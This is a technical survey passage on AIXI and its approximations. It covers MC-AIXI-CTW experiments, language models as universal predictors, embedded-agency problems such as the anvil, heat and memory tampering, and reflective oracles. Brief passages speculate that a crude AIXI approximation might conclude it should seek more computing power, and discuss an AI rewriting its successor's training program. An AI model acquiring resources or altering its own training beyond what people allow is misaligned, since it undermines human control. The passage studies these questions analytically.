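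The mixture assigns a probability of 11/14 (about 0.79) to the next bit being 1. After four bits, most of the weight has shifted to the tree that captures the pattern.

With deeper trees, the agent can't list its hypotheses. There are 26 trees of depth at most 3 and about 2 × 10¹¹ of depth at most 6, and the experiments used depths from 32 to 96. Context tree weighting, a compression method from 1995, computes the exact average anyway. It keeps one large tree with counts at every node. At each node $n$ above the maximum depth, it averages two possibilities, that the true tree stops there or that it branches further:

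$$P_w^{n}=\tfrac12 P_{\text{count}}^{n}+\tfrac12 P_w^{n0}P_w^{n1}$$

Here $P_{\text{count}}^{n}$ is the probability of the bits seen in node $n$'s context, computed from the node's counts, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the node's two branches. The value at the root is the average over all the trees. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from the root, so the work per bit is proportional to the tree's depth.

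The drawback is a short memory. In the Pac-Man experiment described below, each cycle takes up 26 bits and the trees use only the previous 96 bits, which is less than four cycles. The counts reflect everything the agent has experienced, but a ghost that disappeared from view five moves ago doesn't affect its next prediction.

### One decision in Pac-Man

In this version of the video game, the agent moves through a maze, collects food and avoids four ghosts. It has four moves and receives 16 bits of observation, so each cycle has 262,144 combinations of move and observation. Planning exactly four cycles ahead would mean considering about 5 × 10²¹ sequences, even before counting the different rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples 500 futures with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which had already worked well in computer Go.

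1. Starting from the real history $h$, the agent picks a first move to simulate. Once it has tried all four, it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of
$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$
The first term is the average reward $\hat V$ of earlier simulations that began with this move, scaled by the number of cycles ahead, $m$, and the range of possible rewards, $\alpha$ to $\beta$. The second is a bonus for moves tried less often, where $T$ counts visits and the designer sets $C$.
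2. It draws a percept from the context trees, bit by bit, and treats it as real for the rest of that simulation.
3. It repeats these two steps until it reaches a situation that the search has not visited before. From there it moves at random until it is four cycles ahead.
4. It adds up the simulated rewards and updates the averages for every situation along the way.
5. After 500 simulations, it plays the move with the highest average, receives the real percept and updates the counts in its trees.

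Later predictions in a simulation depend on the earlier simulated percepts, so the search can assign a higher value to a move because of the information it brings. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the values that exact planning would give under the same mixture.

AIXI's exploration follows from its formula, but exploring this way takes too much computation unless the agent plans only a very short way ahead. Veness and colleagues therefore made their agent move at random part of the time, less often as it gained experience. In the Pac-Man experiment, it still chose about 37% of its moves at random after 100,000 cycles.

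### What MC-AIXI-CTW achieved

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems: a one-dimensional maze, a maze with cheese in it, two versions of a puzzle about a tiger behind a door, a 4 × 4 grid, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a simplified form of poker called Kuhn poker, and Pac-Man. It started each one without knowing the rules. All but Pac-Man have a known best score, and the agent came close to it on all eight. The experience and search it needed for this varied widely:

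| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Time per decision | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Extended Tiger is the best test of planning. The agent has to listen for the tiger while sitting down, then stand up before opening a door. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, which compares first moves by following each with random moves, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. On the other seven problems, the simpler planner scored within 0.05 of the full agent. Veness and colleagues concluded that most of their problems depend more on learning an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

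Tic-tac-toe took so long mainly because the agent had to learn which moves were legal. When Veness and colleagues let the trees take into account whether the last move had been legal, the agent quickly learned to follow the rules. The agent also learned faster when each bit of a percept had its own context tree. The first version, which Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) describe in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, used one tree for all the bits and needed a million cycles to master rock-paper-scissors, while a later version with separate trees needed 10,000. Even the first version learned faster than a rival algorithm called Active-LZ, which was still short of the best score after 100 million cycles.

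The Pac-Man game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable. *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* (2013) reports that its average reward per move was between −1 and 1 after about 50,000 moves, depending on the settings, and between 1 and 1.5 after about 250,000. The paper also reports that a controller that reacted only to its latest observation scored −0.2 after about 50,000 moves. The comparison is rough, because that controller was maximising its total reward per game. Still, it suggests that the game is easier than the number of states implies, because the player can usually see where the nearest food is.

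MC-AIXI-CTW's predictions are guaranteed to improve, with their average squared error falling towards zero, in environments where the next percept depends by fixed rules on a limited number of recent cycles, provided its trees are deep enough. In other environments it may do badly however long it runs, and even some environments the guarantee covers would take far too much experience to learn. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

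### Choosing what to remember

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) replaces the recent bits used for prediction with predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the whole history written in a formal logic. A predicate can summarise thousands of cycles, for example by stating that a quantity has been rising or that the agent has often taken a certain action. The answers to a chosen set of predicates form a compact description of the current situation, from which context tree weighting predicts the next description and reward.

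Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people, using a real email network to determine who had contact with whom. At each step, the agent saw incomplete test results and chose to do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population, or quarantine some or all of it. Positive tests and interventions reduced the agent's reward, and ending the epidemic earned a bonus. The researchers supplied 1,489 predicates, and an automatic procedure kept those that helped identify when a particular reward was likely.

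The agent learned different strategies for different vaccines. When one dose halved the risk of infection and a second halved it again, the agent relied almost entirely on quarantine and ended the epidemic quickly. When the doses cut the risk to a tenth and then a twentieth, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine at well-chosen moments. Two older algorithms with the same predicates did not improve with experience in this environment. The new agent also did not improve when a standard method, random forests, selected its predicates, so much of its success came from the selection procedure.

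The agent also kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses had no effect. None of its predicates contained enough information to reveal this. AIXI would eventually have found the pattern, since a short program can count doses, but this kind of agent can only learn patterns that are expressible in the predicates its designers gave it.

### Training a network to act as the mixture

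A neural network trained on sequences from many different sources can learn to give nearly the same predictions as a weighted average of those sources, without needing a list of hypotheses. The training penalises the network by $-\log p$ whenever it gave probability $p$ to the symbol that came next. Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that always lands heads. Among the sequences that begin with heads, five sixths continue with heads, so the network minimises its average penalty by giving heads a probability of 5/6. That is also the Bayesian answer for someone who knows about both coins and has seen one head. The network does the averaging once, during training, and afterwards produces each prediction directly.

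In principle, the same training method leads to Solomonoff's predictor, because a network trained on the output of random programs would learn to imitate his weights $M(x)$. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Grau-Moya and others, *Learning Universal Predictors*, for the idea that training with this penalty could reach this universal limit. Real training falls short of it because engineers have to stop programs that run too long, and a network of limited size may be unable to represent the best predictor or may fail to find it.

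Large language models come from the same kind of training, with text from the internet in place of random programs. Genewein and colleagues argue that this can be seen as approximating universal prediction under limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. Human writing reflects a huge variety of tasks and processes, and a model has to learn many of their regularities to predict it well. The data then shape the model's starting assumptions, as the choice of universal Turing machine does in AIXI. Because AIXI's behaviour can depend heavily on that choice, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from the sources that matter and letting training set the starting assumptions.

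To turn a predictor into an agent, the AIXI recipe would add explicit planning, such as a search through possible continuations before the model acts. Genewein and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that the predictor could do most of the planning itself, an idea behind Self-AIXI, which a later section describes. They leave open how closely today's agent software follows the recipe, and whether models fine-tuned with rewards learn to plan internally. They see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking the approach much further, but call their arguments incomplete. They note that current models still struggle with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning, and concede that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

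A member of AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation that announced its launch in July 2026, made a stronger claim in the discussion below the announcement: "the best known AIXI approximation is LLMs". This is a judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody can compute the intelligence score on which AIXI ranks highest. It is plausible if the standard is breadth, since MC-AIXI-CTW needed half a million cycles to learn tic-tac-toe, while a language model can play it from a description of the rules. But MC-AIXI-CTW follows the AIXI formula more closely, because it computes an explicit mixture and searches for the action with the highest expected reward. The two approaches could be combined in an agent that AIXI Labs calls MC-AIXI-LLM, in which a language model would propose the possible actions and write programs that calculate the reward.

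Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the whole process that trains a language model. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

### Whether trained agents are converging on AIXI

The founders of AIXI Labs believe that reinforcement learners that keep learning and care about rewards far in the future come to resemble some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. If they are right, theorems about AIXI could help predict dangers in systems that do not yet exist. They say the claim needs a more rigorous formulation, and they are unsure what path such agents would take or how close to AIXI they would come. They don't know, for example, how to model an agent that reasons about itself as it improves, or how limits on computation and model size affect its preference for simple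 explanations. They also ask whether some other limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's. The mixture that Wyeth published a month later bears on this question.

A commenter on the announcement objected that it conflates two claims. The commenter found it plausible that somebody could define a sequence of long-horizon agents that approaches something like AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems that companies are building, with the training methods they favour, form such a sequence.

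The first claim is close to a theorem already. The limit-computable agents of the previous section get within any chosen distance of AIXI's expected reward if they compute for long enough before acting. The second is a prediction about engineering. As the commenter observes, developers have settled on pretraining followed by episodic reinforcement learning, in which the model collects reward for one limited task at a time. An agent that maximises its reward within each episode has no reason to give up reward now for the sake of a later one, whereas AIXI makes such trades over its whole life. The commenter expects developers to keep to short episodes because it is easier for people to judge what deserves a reward in them. (Whether a reward is a goal in itself or a signal of what people want is a dispute for a later section.)

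AIXI Labs can answer part of this because its claim concerns only agents with long horizons that never stop learning. But the claim then depends on developers choosing to build such agents, and AIXI Labs says that, if anything, it will argue against using reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI. The commenter asked for a sequence of agents that starts with current training methods and uses longer episodes at each step, ending with something like AIXI. Without such a sequence, theorems about AIXI apply to today's systems only by analogy.

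### Learning with a fixed procedure

None of these systems improves itself in the way a self-modifying AIXI would. MC-AIXI-CTW came closest, in an experiment with its search. In step 3 above, the agent finishes each simulation with random moves. Veness and colleagues replaced these with moves from a second set of context trees, which learned to predict the moves that the agent's search had chosen. In the cheese maze, with 100 simulations per decision, the version with random moves averaged about −1 per cycle, no better than wandering without ever finding the cheese. The version that learned from its own choices averaged more than 0, so it must have been finding the cheese in fewer than 11 steps on average.

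The agent's search improved with practice, and its better choices then gave it better examples to learn from. However, people had decided in advance what it would learn, by what method and where the result would be used. They had also fixed the number of bits its trees look back. If 96 bits were too few, the agent would keep predicting badly, because none of its actions could change that number. It followed a single policy throughout, so by the definition of Everitt and colleagues it was learning and not modifying itself.

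The epidemic agent selects its own predicates, but it can't invent new ones or revise the selection procedure. Engineers choose the rule by which training changes a language model's billions of weights, as well as the data, the penalty and when to stop. A language model that can write software could in principle rewrite the program that trains its successor, but only if people give it access to that program and a way to decide which changes to keep.

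## An agent inside the world it predicts

A language model that rewrote the program for training its successor would be changing files on a physical computer, in the same world as its users. The AIXI formula cannot describe an agent running on such a computer, because in AIXI nothing in the environment can alter the calculation that turns percepts into actions.

A physical AIXI would violate this assumption. Events in the world could overwrite the program that chooses its actions or alter its record of the past. Its calculations would use energy and give off heat, which other machines could detect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes embedded agents as smaller than their environment and made of parts similar to those in it. Such an agent can improve itself by replacing its parts, but it can also break.

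AIXI is also missing from its own class of computable hypotheses, and making the agent computable doesn't solve the problem. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, considers a predictor that simulates only worlds needing at most $t$ steps of computation per turn. Simulating many such worlds takes the predictor more than $t$ steps per turn, so any world that contains it also needs more than $t$ steps, and the predictor gives that world zero probability.

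*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a defender, argues that Solomonoff's method is a poor foundation for AI because of this separation from the world, rather than because it is incomputable. How much the separation matters in practice depends on whether an agent that can't represent itself could still learn to protect its hardware.

### Dropping an anvil

In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what would happen. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox traces the difficulty to AIXI's definition, which assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action up to its horizon, even if its hardware is destroyed before then.

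Better knowledge of physics would not correct the assumption. Suppose one of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that simulates the room, the anvil and the robot in complete detail. The program still takes the agent's next action as an input, and AIXI supplies the action that maximizes expected reward. Even if the anvil crushes the simulated processor, the next action still comes from outside the simulation.

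AIXI can, however, represent some of the consequences. An anvil would also smash the robot's camera and motors, and AIXI's hypotheses include worlds in which percepts stop after such a blow or the agent's actions no longer have any effect. Under the recursive formula, a future in which percepts stop brings no further reward, so AIXI would avoid the anvil if it gave these hypotheses enough weight. It would have to give them that weight before the first blow, since it would learn nothing afterwards.

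According to a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice. An agent with a camera can watch its own hand as it writes, and it will form a model of its hardware from what it sees, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. Engineers could also give the agent a negative reward for any contact that endangers its hardware. Pain protects people in much the same way, and people who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly.

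Guided experience could therefore teach AIXI to avoid anvils, though no theorem guarantees it. The exception in Hutter's argument matters because some damage affects only the part that produces the actions.

### Games that depend on the agent's hardware

Some outcomes depend on which program the agent is running, unlike the damage an anvil does. A 2014 online debate centered on a game of this kind, set in a small simulated world. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another robot, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if it inspects Rob's memory and finds a program that clearly commits Rob to dropping its own cargo. Rob must therefore replace its program for a turn. Critics of AIXI pointed out that AIXItl could never win this game as Rob, however long it trained, because it can write Rob's next move to the output register but can't change the registers that hold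 its own program.

Defenders of AIXI blamed Rob's wiring, arguing that AIXItl could do what Omega requires if its output went to the program registers. Critics replied that the machine would then stop being AIXItl after its first output, so the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply to it. Even some defenders expected such a machine to overwrite itself with something useless before it had learned the rules.

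One commenter proposed a workaround in which a fixed routine would save a copy of AIXItl, run the program that AIXItl had just written, and then restore the copy. AIXItl would stay the same, and the programs it wrote would be its actions. This answers the claim that AIXItl can never win the game, but it works only because an engineer who understands the danger has put the copy out of AIXItl's reach. AIXItl could not represent the fact that its future depended on the copy.

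The two sides also disagreed about whether AIXI could foresee the effects of replacing itself. Its hypotheses include worlds in which its output has no effect after a certain moment and another program controls the robot. AIXI could plan for that successor by influencing it beforehand. But the successor would have to be computable, so it couldn't be AIXI. AIXI would also have to give this hypothesis enough weight to affect its plans before it had ever seen such a replacement, and a bad replacement might be impossible to undo.

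Soares describes a game called Heating Up, in which nobody needs to read the agent's program. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires a very long calculation, which heats up the agent's computer. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the agent gets 0 whatever it does. In AIXI's framework, the reward can depend on which actions the agent takes but not on how it works them out, so no environment in AIXI's class can represent the game. In the 2014 debate, the critics used a two-player version and added that AIXItl could not keep its computer cool even if that were the best strategy, because it runs through its vast list of programs in every cycle.

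Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers the Heating Up game a poor example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations run on its hardware, it will learn that some of them produce heat, just as it would learn any other effect of its actions. If it doesn't control them, the game is unfair to it, although it can still learn from similar situations to predict that it will heat up. The details depend on where one draws the agent's boundary.

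Wyeth's criticism refutes the claim that AIXI could not learn about the heat from experience, but it does not answer Soares's objection to the theory. AIXI's measure of intelligence gives two agents the same score if they choose the same actions, even if one calculates for much longer than the other and only one of them would set off the thermometer.

Wyeth suggests a harder version, in which the heat disrupts the agent's own processor and makes it take actions it did not intend. AIXI would not learn to expect this, because it plans its own decisions and never predicts them.

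### A robot in a radioactive room

Wyeth credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler example, a robot that cleans up the site of a nuclear disaster. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave.

Suppose that in one such room the right action earns 10 and the wrong action loses 20, while staying outside earns 1. If radiation turns the right action into the wrong one half the time, entering is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average. An AIXI robot that remembers the actions it actually took correctly learns what each action earns or loses. It plans to take the right one, so it values entering at 10 and goes back in. More visits don't help, because the robot attributes every loss to a wrong action and still expects to take the right one next time.

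If the radiation affects only the motors, the robot remembers taking the right action and then losing 20. Ordinary AIXI can learn from this that the room is dangerous, just as it could learn that a floor is slippery. It fails only when the damage occurs before the agent records its action.

Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant called hardened AIXI that can also learn from this kind of damage. At every step, it uses its remembered percepts to recalculate which actions it would have chosen, then plans as if it had taken them. In the robot's revised history, the right action leads to a loss on about half the visits. So hypotheses in which the room distorts the robot's actions gain weight, and the robot learns to stay out.

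| Agent | Action it associates with the losses | Value it gives to entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AIXI | The wrong one | 10 | Enters |
| Hardened AIXI | The right one | −5 | Stays outside |

Let $f$ be the rule by which the world turns chosen actions into actual ones, $\mu$ the true environment, and $\mu_f$ an environment that applies the same distortion after the action has left the agent. Then

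$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{hard}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

The left side is the expected reward of hardened AIXI when the world corrupts its decisions. The right side is the expected reward of ordinary AIXI when its decisions are uncorrupted but its motors are unreliable. If a program can compute the distortion, $\mu_f$ is one of the environments AIXI considers, so AIXI can learn about it in the usual way.

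Hardening might also help with the anvil. Engineers could first interfere with the agent's processor in small, reversible ways, so that it learns how physical changes distort its actions. It might then infer that a crushing blow would distort them permanently. This argument is informal and assumes a very good approximation of AIXI. If a cruder approximation gained computing power, it might treat its own earlier mistakes as corruption. It might even conclude that more computing power prevents corruption, which would give it a reason to seek more, though nobody has proved this would happen.

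### When memory is part of the world

Hardened AIXI relies on an accurate record of its percepts. Orseau and Ring examine what happens when the environment can change an agent's memory but not its program.

The agent can detect some changes to its memory by recalculating its past actions. If the memory contains an action that its policy would not have chosen, the record is false. But an environment can evade this check by letting the history grow by ten steps, deleting the last five, changing the last observation that remains, and repeating the process. The agent would have taken every action still in the record, so it finds nothing wrong, even though the number of alterations keeps growing.

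A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but it would not be enough to protect an agent that maximises reward. In some environments such an agent eventually stops exploring, and a program can then predict its actions. An environment that can predict these actions can construct a false past of the right length that is consistent with them. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an environment could make only finitely many undetected changes to the memory of an agent that seeks knowledge instead. Such an agent remains unpredictable because it keeps performing experiments that distinguish between its hypotheses.

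Unreliable memory can also make random behaviour better than any fixed rule. Suppose an environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after each step, until the agent does something different from what it did in the second step. Doing something different earns a reward of 1. AIXI, like any agent that follows a fixed rule, always responds to the same memory with the same action, so it would repeat itself forever and earn nothing. If there are two actions, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin earns the reward about half the time.

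An agent that knew its memory might be false would have to consider which worlds were likely to have produced it. It would not know how many steps had passed. Orseau and Ring propose assigning probabilities by treating all possible sequences of past actions as equally likely and giving later moments less weight. This can give odd results, for example when an agent's memory consists of $L$ random bits. A world that faithfully records the agent's actions would produce this memory only after one particular sequence of $L$ actions, which has probability $2^{-L}$. The formula reduces this world's weight further because $L$ steps must have passed. A world that ignores the agent and always supplies those same bits takes about $L$ bits to describe, so its weight is also about $2^{-L}$, but is not reduced for time. The agent would therefore find the world that records its actions less plausible than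 the one that ignores them. Orseau and Ring suggest that there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

### Predicting one's own actions

Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs that nothing in the world explains. The most direct fix is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, so that a single program must account for both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Other researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

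Joint AIXI still chooses its actions by planning, but it also learns from them. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. One gave a probability of 0.9 to the action the agent has just taken, and the other gave it 0.1. Joint AIXI changes their weights to 0.9 and 0.1 before it receives the next percept, while ordinary AIXI would leave both at 0.5. Wyeth suggests that this could help an agent in games against copies of itself.

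Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply to joint AIXI, because it requires the whole sequence to come from a source within the hypothesis class, and joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside that class. Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

The test environment echoes the agent. Each action is 0 or 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the action. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes certain of this rule, and the probability it gives to the correct percept keeps falling below some fixed number less than 1. The probability of the whole series of percepts is the product of these probabilities, so it shrinks to zero. For example, a hundred predictions at 0.9 would reduce it to less than 3 in 100,000. With ordinary AIXI's mixture, this product can never fall below the weight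 of the echo environment, because that environment is one of the mixture's hypotheses and always predicts the percept correctly.

No program can print the sequences of actions that cause this failure. If one could, a slightly longer program could print the echoes as well, and Solomonoff's predictor would learn the whole sequence.

A small change to the predictor, called normalisation, avoids the failure. It divides each of the universal mixture's probabilities for the next symbol, which can add up to less than 1, by their sum. If the correct bit has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.001, the correct bit's probability becomes 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor becomes almost certain of the next percept in any deterministic environment that never stops, whatever actions the adversary chooses. The original predictor therefore fails in the echo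 environment because it keeps assigning some probability to the sequence ending, not because it predicts the wrong bit.

These results don't settle whether joint AIXI would work. A running agent would choose its own actions and might never produce a sequence that causes the failure. The positive result holds for every action sequence, including any the agent would choose, but a guarantee that must hold even for adversarial actions can't be as strong. This one gives no rate of learning and applies only to deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't extend to stochastic ones, though the question is open. The guarantee also covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so the agent could still misjudge the alternatives. Reflective oracles, the subject of the next section, remove the need to treat the agent's actions as adversarial by including its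 policy in the hypothesis class.

### An agent that the world computes

Joint AIXI has different beliefs from AIXI, but its computation still takes place outside the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moves the agent inside in two stages. The first stage puts the agent's code and memory in the environment. The agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program runs. An outside computer still does the agent's computation. The second stage removes that computer, and the environment carries out the computation as well. The agent is now a string of bits in the world, and it has only as much time and memory as the world allows.

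The best agent is then the best string to start with:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the initial program, of at most $l$ bits, and $\pi_t$ is what the world has turned it into by time $t$. The function $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next state, $u$ scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much each moment counts. This formula has one maximum, at the start, whereas AIXI's has one for every cycle. The programmers make the only choice, which is what program to install. The laws of the world determine the rest, including whether the program learns, plans or rewrites itself.

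Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and its utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart. If the heart has a 1 in 10 chance of being destroyed at each step under one initial program, it lasts 10 steps on average. A program that learns to dodge the moving patterns and reduces the chance to 1 in 100 is a better agent, because its heart lasts 100 steps on average. That program need not contain the utility function.

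This model covers all the dangers described above (an anvil, waste heat, radiation and a false memory), because in each case the world can change the agent's bits or the agent's computation can change the world. Even predicting the effects of an action has physical effects, so the agent seems to need to predict its own predictions. The equation avoids this regress by scoring complete programs on their results, whether or not they reason about themselves. The problem returns when a designer specifies how the agent reasons. *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a version of this problem based on formal logic, in which an agent may put off an important task forever.

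The model's generality is also the main objection to it. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Soares points out that whoever uses the equation must supply $\rho$, which has to express everything they believe about the world. AIXI, by contrast, comes with a universal prior and a rule for learning. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the framework is not the basis of a solution for embedded agents that change over time.

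Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$, and that their model makes the actions of a specialised AI harder to reason about than earlier frameworks did. They present the equation as a precise statement of what the builders of a general AI are trying to achieve. The equation gives a standard for comparing designs, which AIXI's measure cannot provide when the hardware matters. But the only method it offers for finding a good program is to compare all programs of up to $l$ bits, in a world whose laws the designer only partly knows.

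*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent, and measures the agent's capabilities by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its inputs and outputs. A designer would still have to work out how an agent smaller than its world could represent itself and the versions that might replace it.

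## Agents that can model themselves

A program that could predict every other program would face the same kind of contradiction that showed AIXI to be incomputable, because someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite. (A standard technique lets a program contain a full description of itself.)

More computing power does not help, since even a halting oracle can determine only what ordinary programs do, not what programs that consult the same oracle do. An agent with such an oracle could model any computable world, but not a world containing an agent like itself. Reflective oracles can answer questions about programs that consult them, and they avoid contradiction by answering some of these questions at random.

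### The program that does the opposite

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define a device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program $M$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?" The program $M$ can toss coins and can also consult the device. Write $O(M,p)$ for the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If $M$ always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must obey two rules:

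$$P(M=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1,\qquad P(M=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

Let $D$ be the program that queries the oracle on whether $D$ will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, so that $D$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were less than 1/2, $D$ would output 1 more than half the time, and the rules would require the oracle always to answer yes, so $q$ would have to be 1. If $q$ were more than 1/2, the rules would require the oracle always to answer no, so $q$ would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictions, so $q$ must be 1/2. The oracle then answers by tossing a fair coin, and $D$ outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case where the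 rules allow a random answer.

$D$ can't contradict the oracle by changing the threshold. If it asks about 0.7 instead, the oracle answers yes 30% of the time, and $D$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7. To contradict the oracle, a program would have to determine whether a probability exactly equals the threshold, which the random answers prevent.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions by asking it one question. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program $E$ that simulates the world and outputs 1 with probability $(u_1-u_0+1)/2$. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if the answer is no. If $u_0=0.8$ and $u_1=0.6$, the probability is 0.4, so the agent takes action 0.

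The simulated world can contain other agents that choose in the same way. Each agent asks the oracle a question instead of simulating the others, because agents that simulated one another would never finish. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two of these agents would each play heads half the time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one they play.

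### Reflective AIXI

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives Solomonoff's predictor access to a reflective oracle. The predictor's hypotheses are programs that read the bits so far, may consult the oracle, and output the next bit. Some of these programs never finish, so the predictor replaces each one with a version that finishes.

The replacement tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the oracle whether the original program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. On tails, it asks the same question, but moves the threshold to 3/4 for yes or 1/4 for no and tosses again. For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the answers at the thresholds 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and 11/16 are yes, no, yes and yes. The replacement stops at these thresholds with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so the yes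 answers contribute 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16, or 0.6875. Later thresholds bring the total to 0.7. If the original sometimes runs forever, the oracle's answers determine how the probability of that happening is divided between the outputs 0 and 1.

The predictor then works as follows.

1. Draw one of these programs at random.
2. Compute the probability that it would have produced the bits observed so far.
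3. Keep the program with that probability, and otherwise return to step 1.
4. Run the program and output its next bit.

Because this procedure is a program that consults the oracle, it belongs to its own class of hypotheses. An environment that always outputs the bit the predictor considers less likely will defeat any computable predictor. But this procedure gives each bit a probability of 1/2, and the environment's bits really are random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the predictions converge to the true probabilities in every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce.

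Reflective AIXI plans with a mixture of this kind, and its hypotheses can include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that its policy also needs nothing beyond the oracle. After history $h$, the agent compares actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by asking whether the following probability is greater than 1/2:

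$$\frac{V^*(h\alpha)-V^*(h\beta)+1}{2}$$

Here $V^*$ is the best achievable expected reward after each action. Ties can make ordinary AIXI harder to compute, but they cause no trouble here because the oracle picks one of the tied actions at random, and either is optimal.

### Searching for an oracle

The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible questions and builds a table of answers. At stage $k$, the table covers the first $k$ questions and gives each one's probability of a yes as a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The algorithm runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps, using the table whenever they consult the oracle, and checks whether the results contradict the table. If they don't, it adds another question and makes the probabilities more precise. If no extension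 of the table passes the check, it goes back and changes earlier answers.

Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the algorithm can revise any given answer only finitely often. Every answer therefore converges.

A reflective oracle therefore can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use it to calculate the probability of each answer from the limit-computable oracle without asking the question. The program could do this for a question about its own behavior, then do the opposite of the likelier answer. Because the program would involve no randomness, the oracle would have to answer with certainty, and its answer would be wrong.

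Reflective AIXI is therefore limit-computable even when it must be exactly optimal. For ordinary AIXI, researchers have proved this only for ε-optimal versions. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, partly because this algorithm suggests a way to approximate it. But an agent using the algorithm would still have no way to determine when to stop computing and act.

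### Learning about equals

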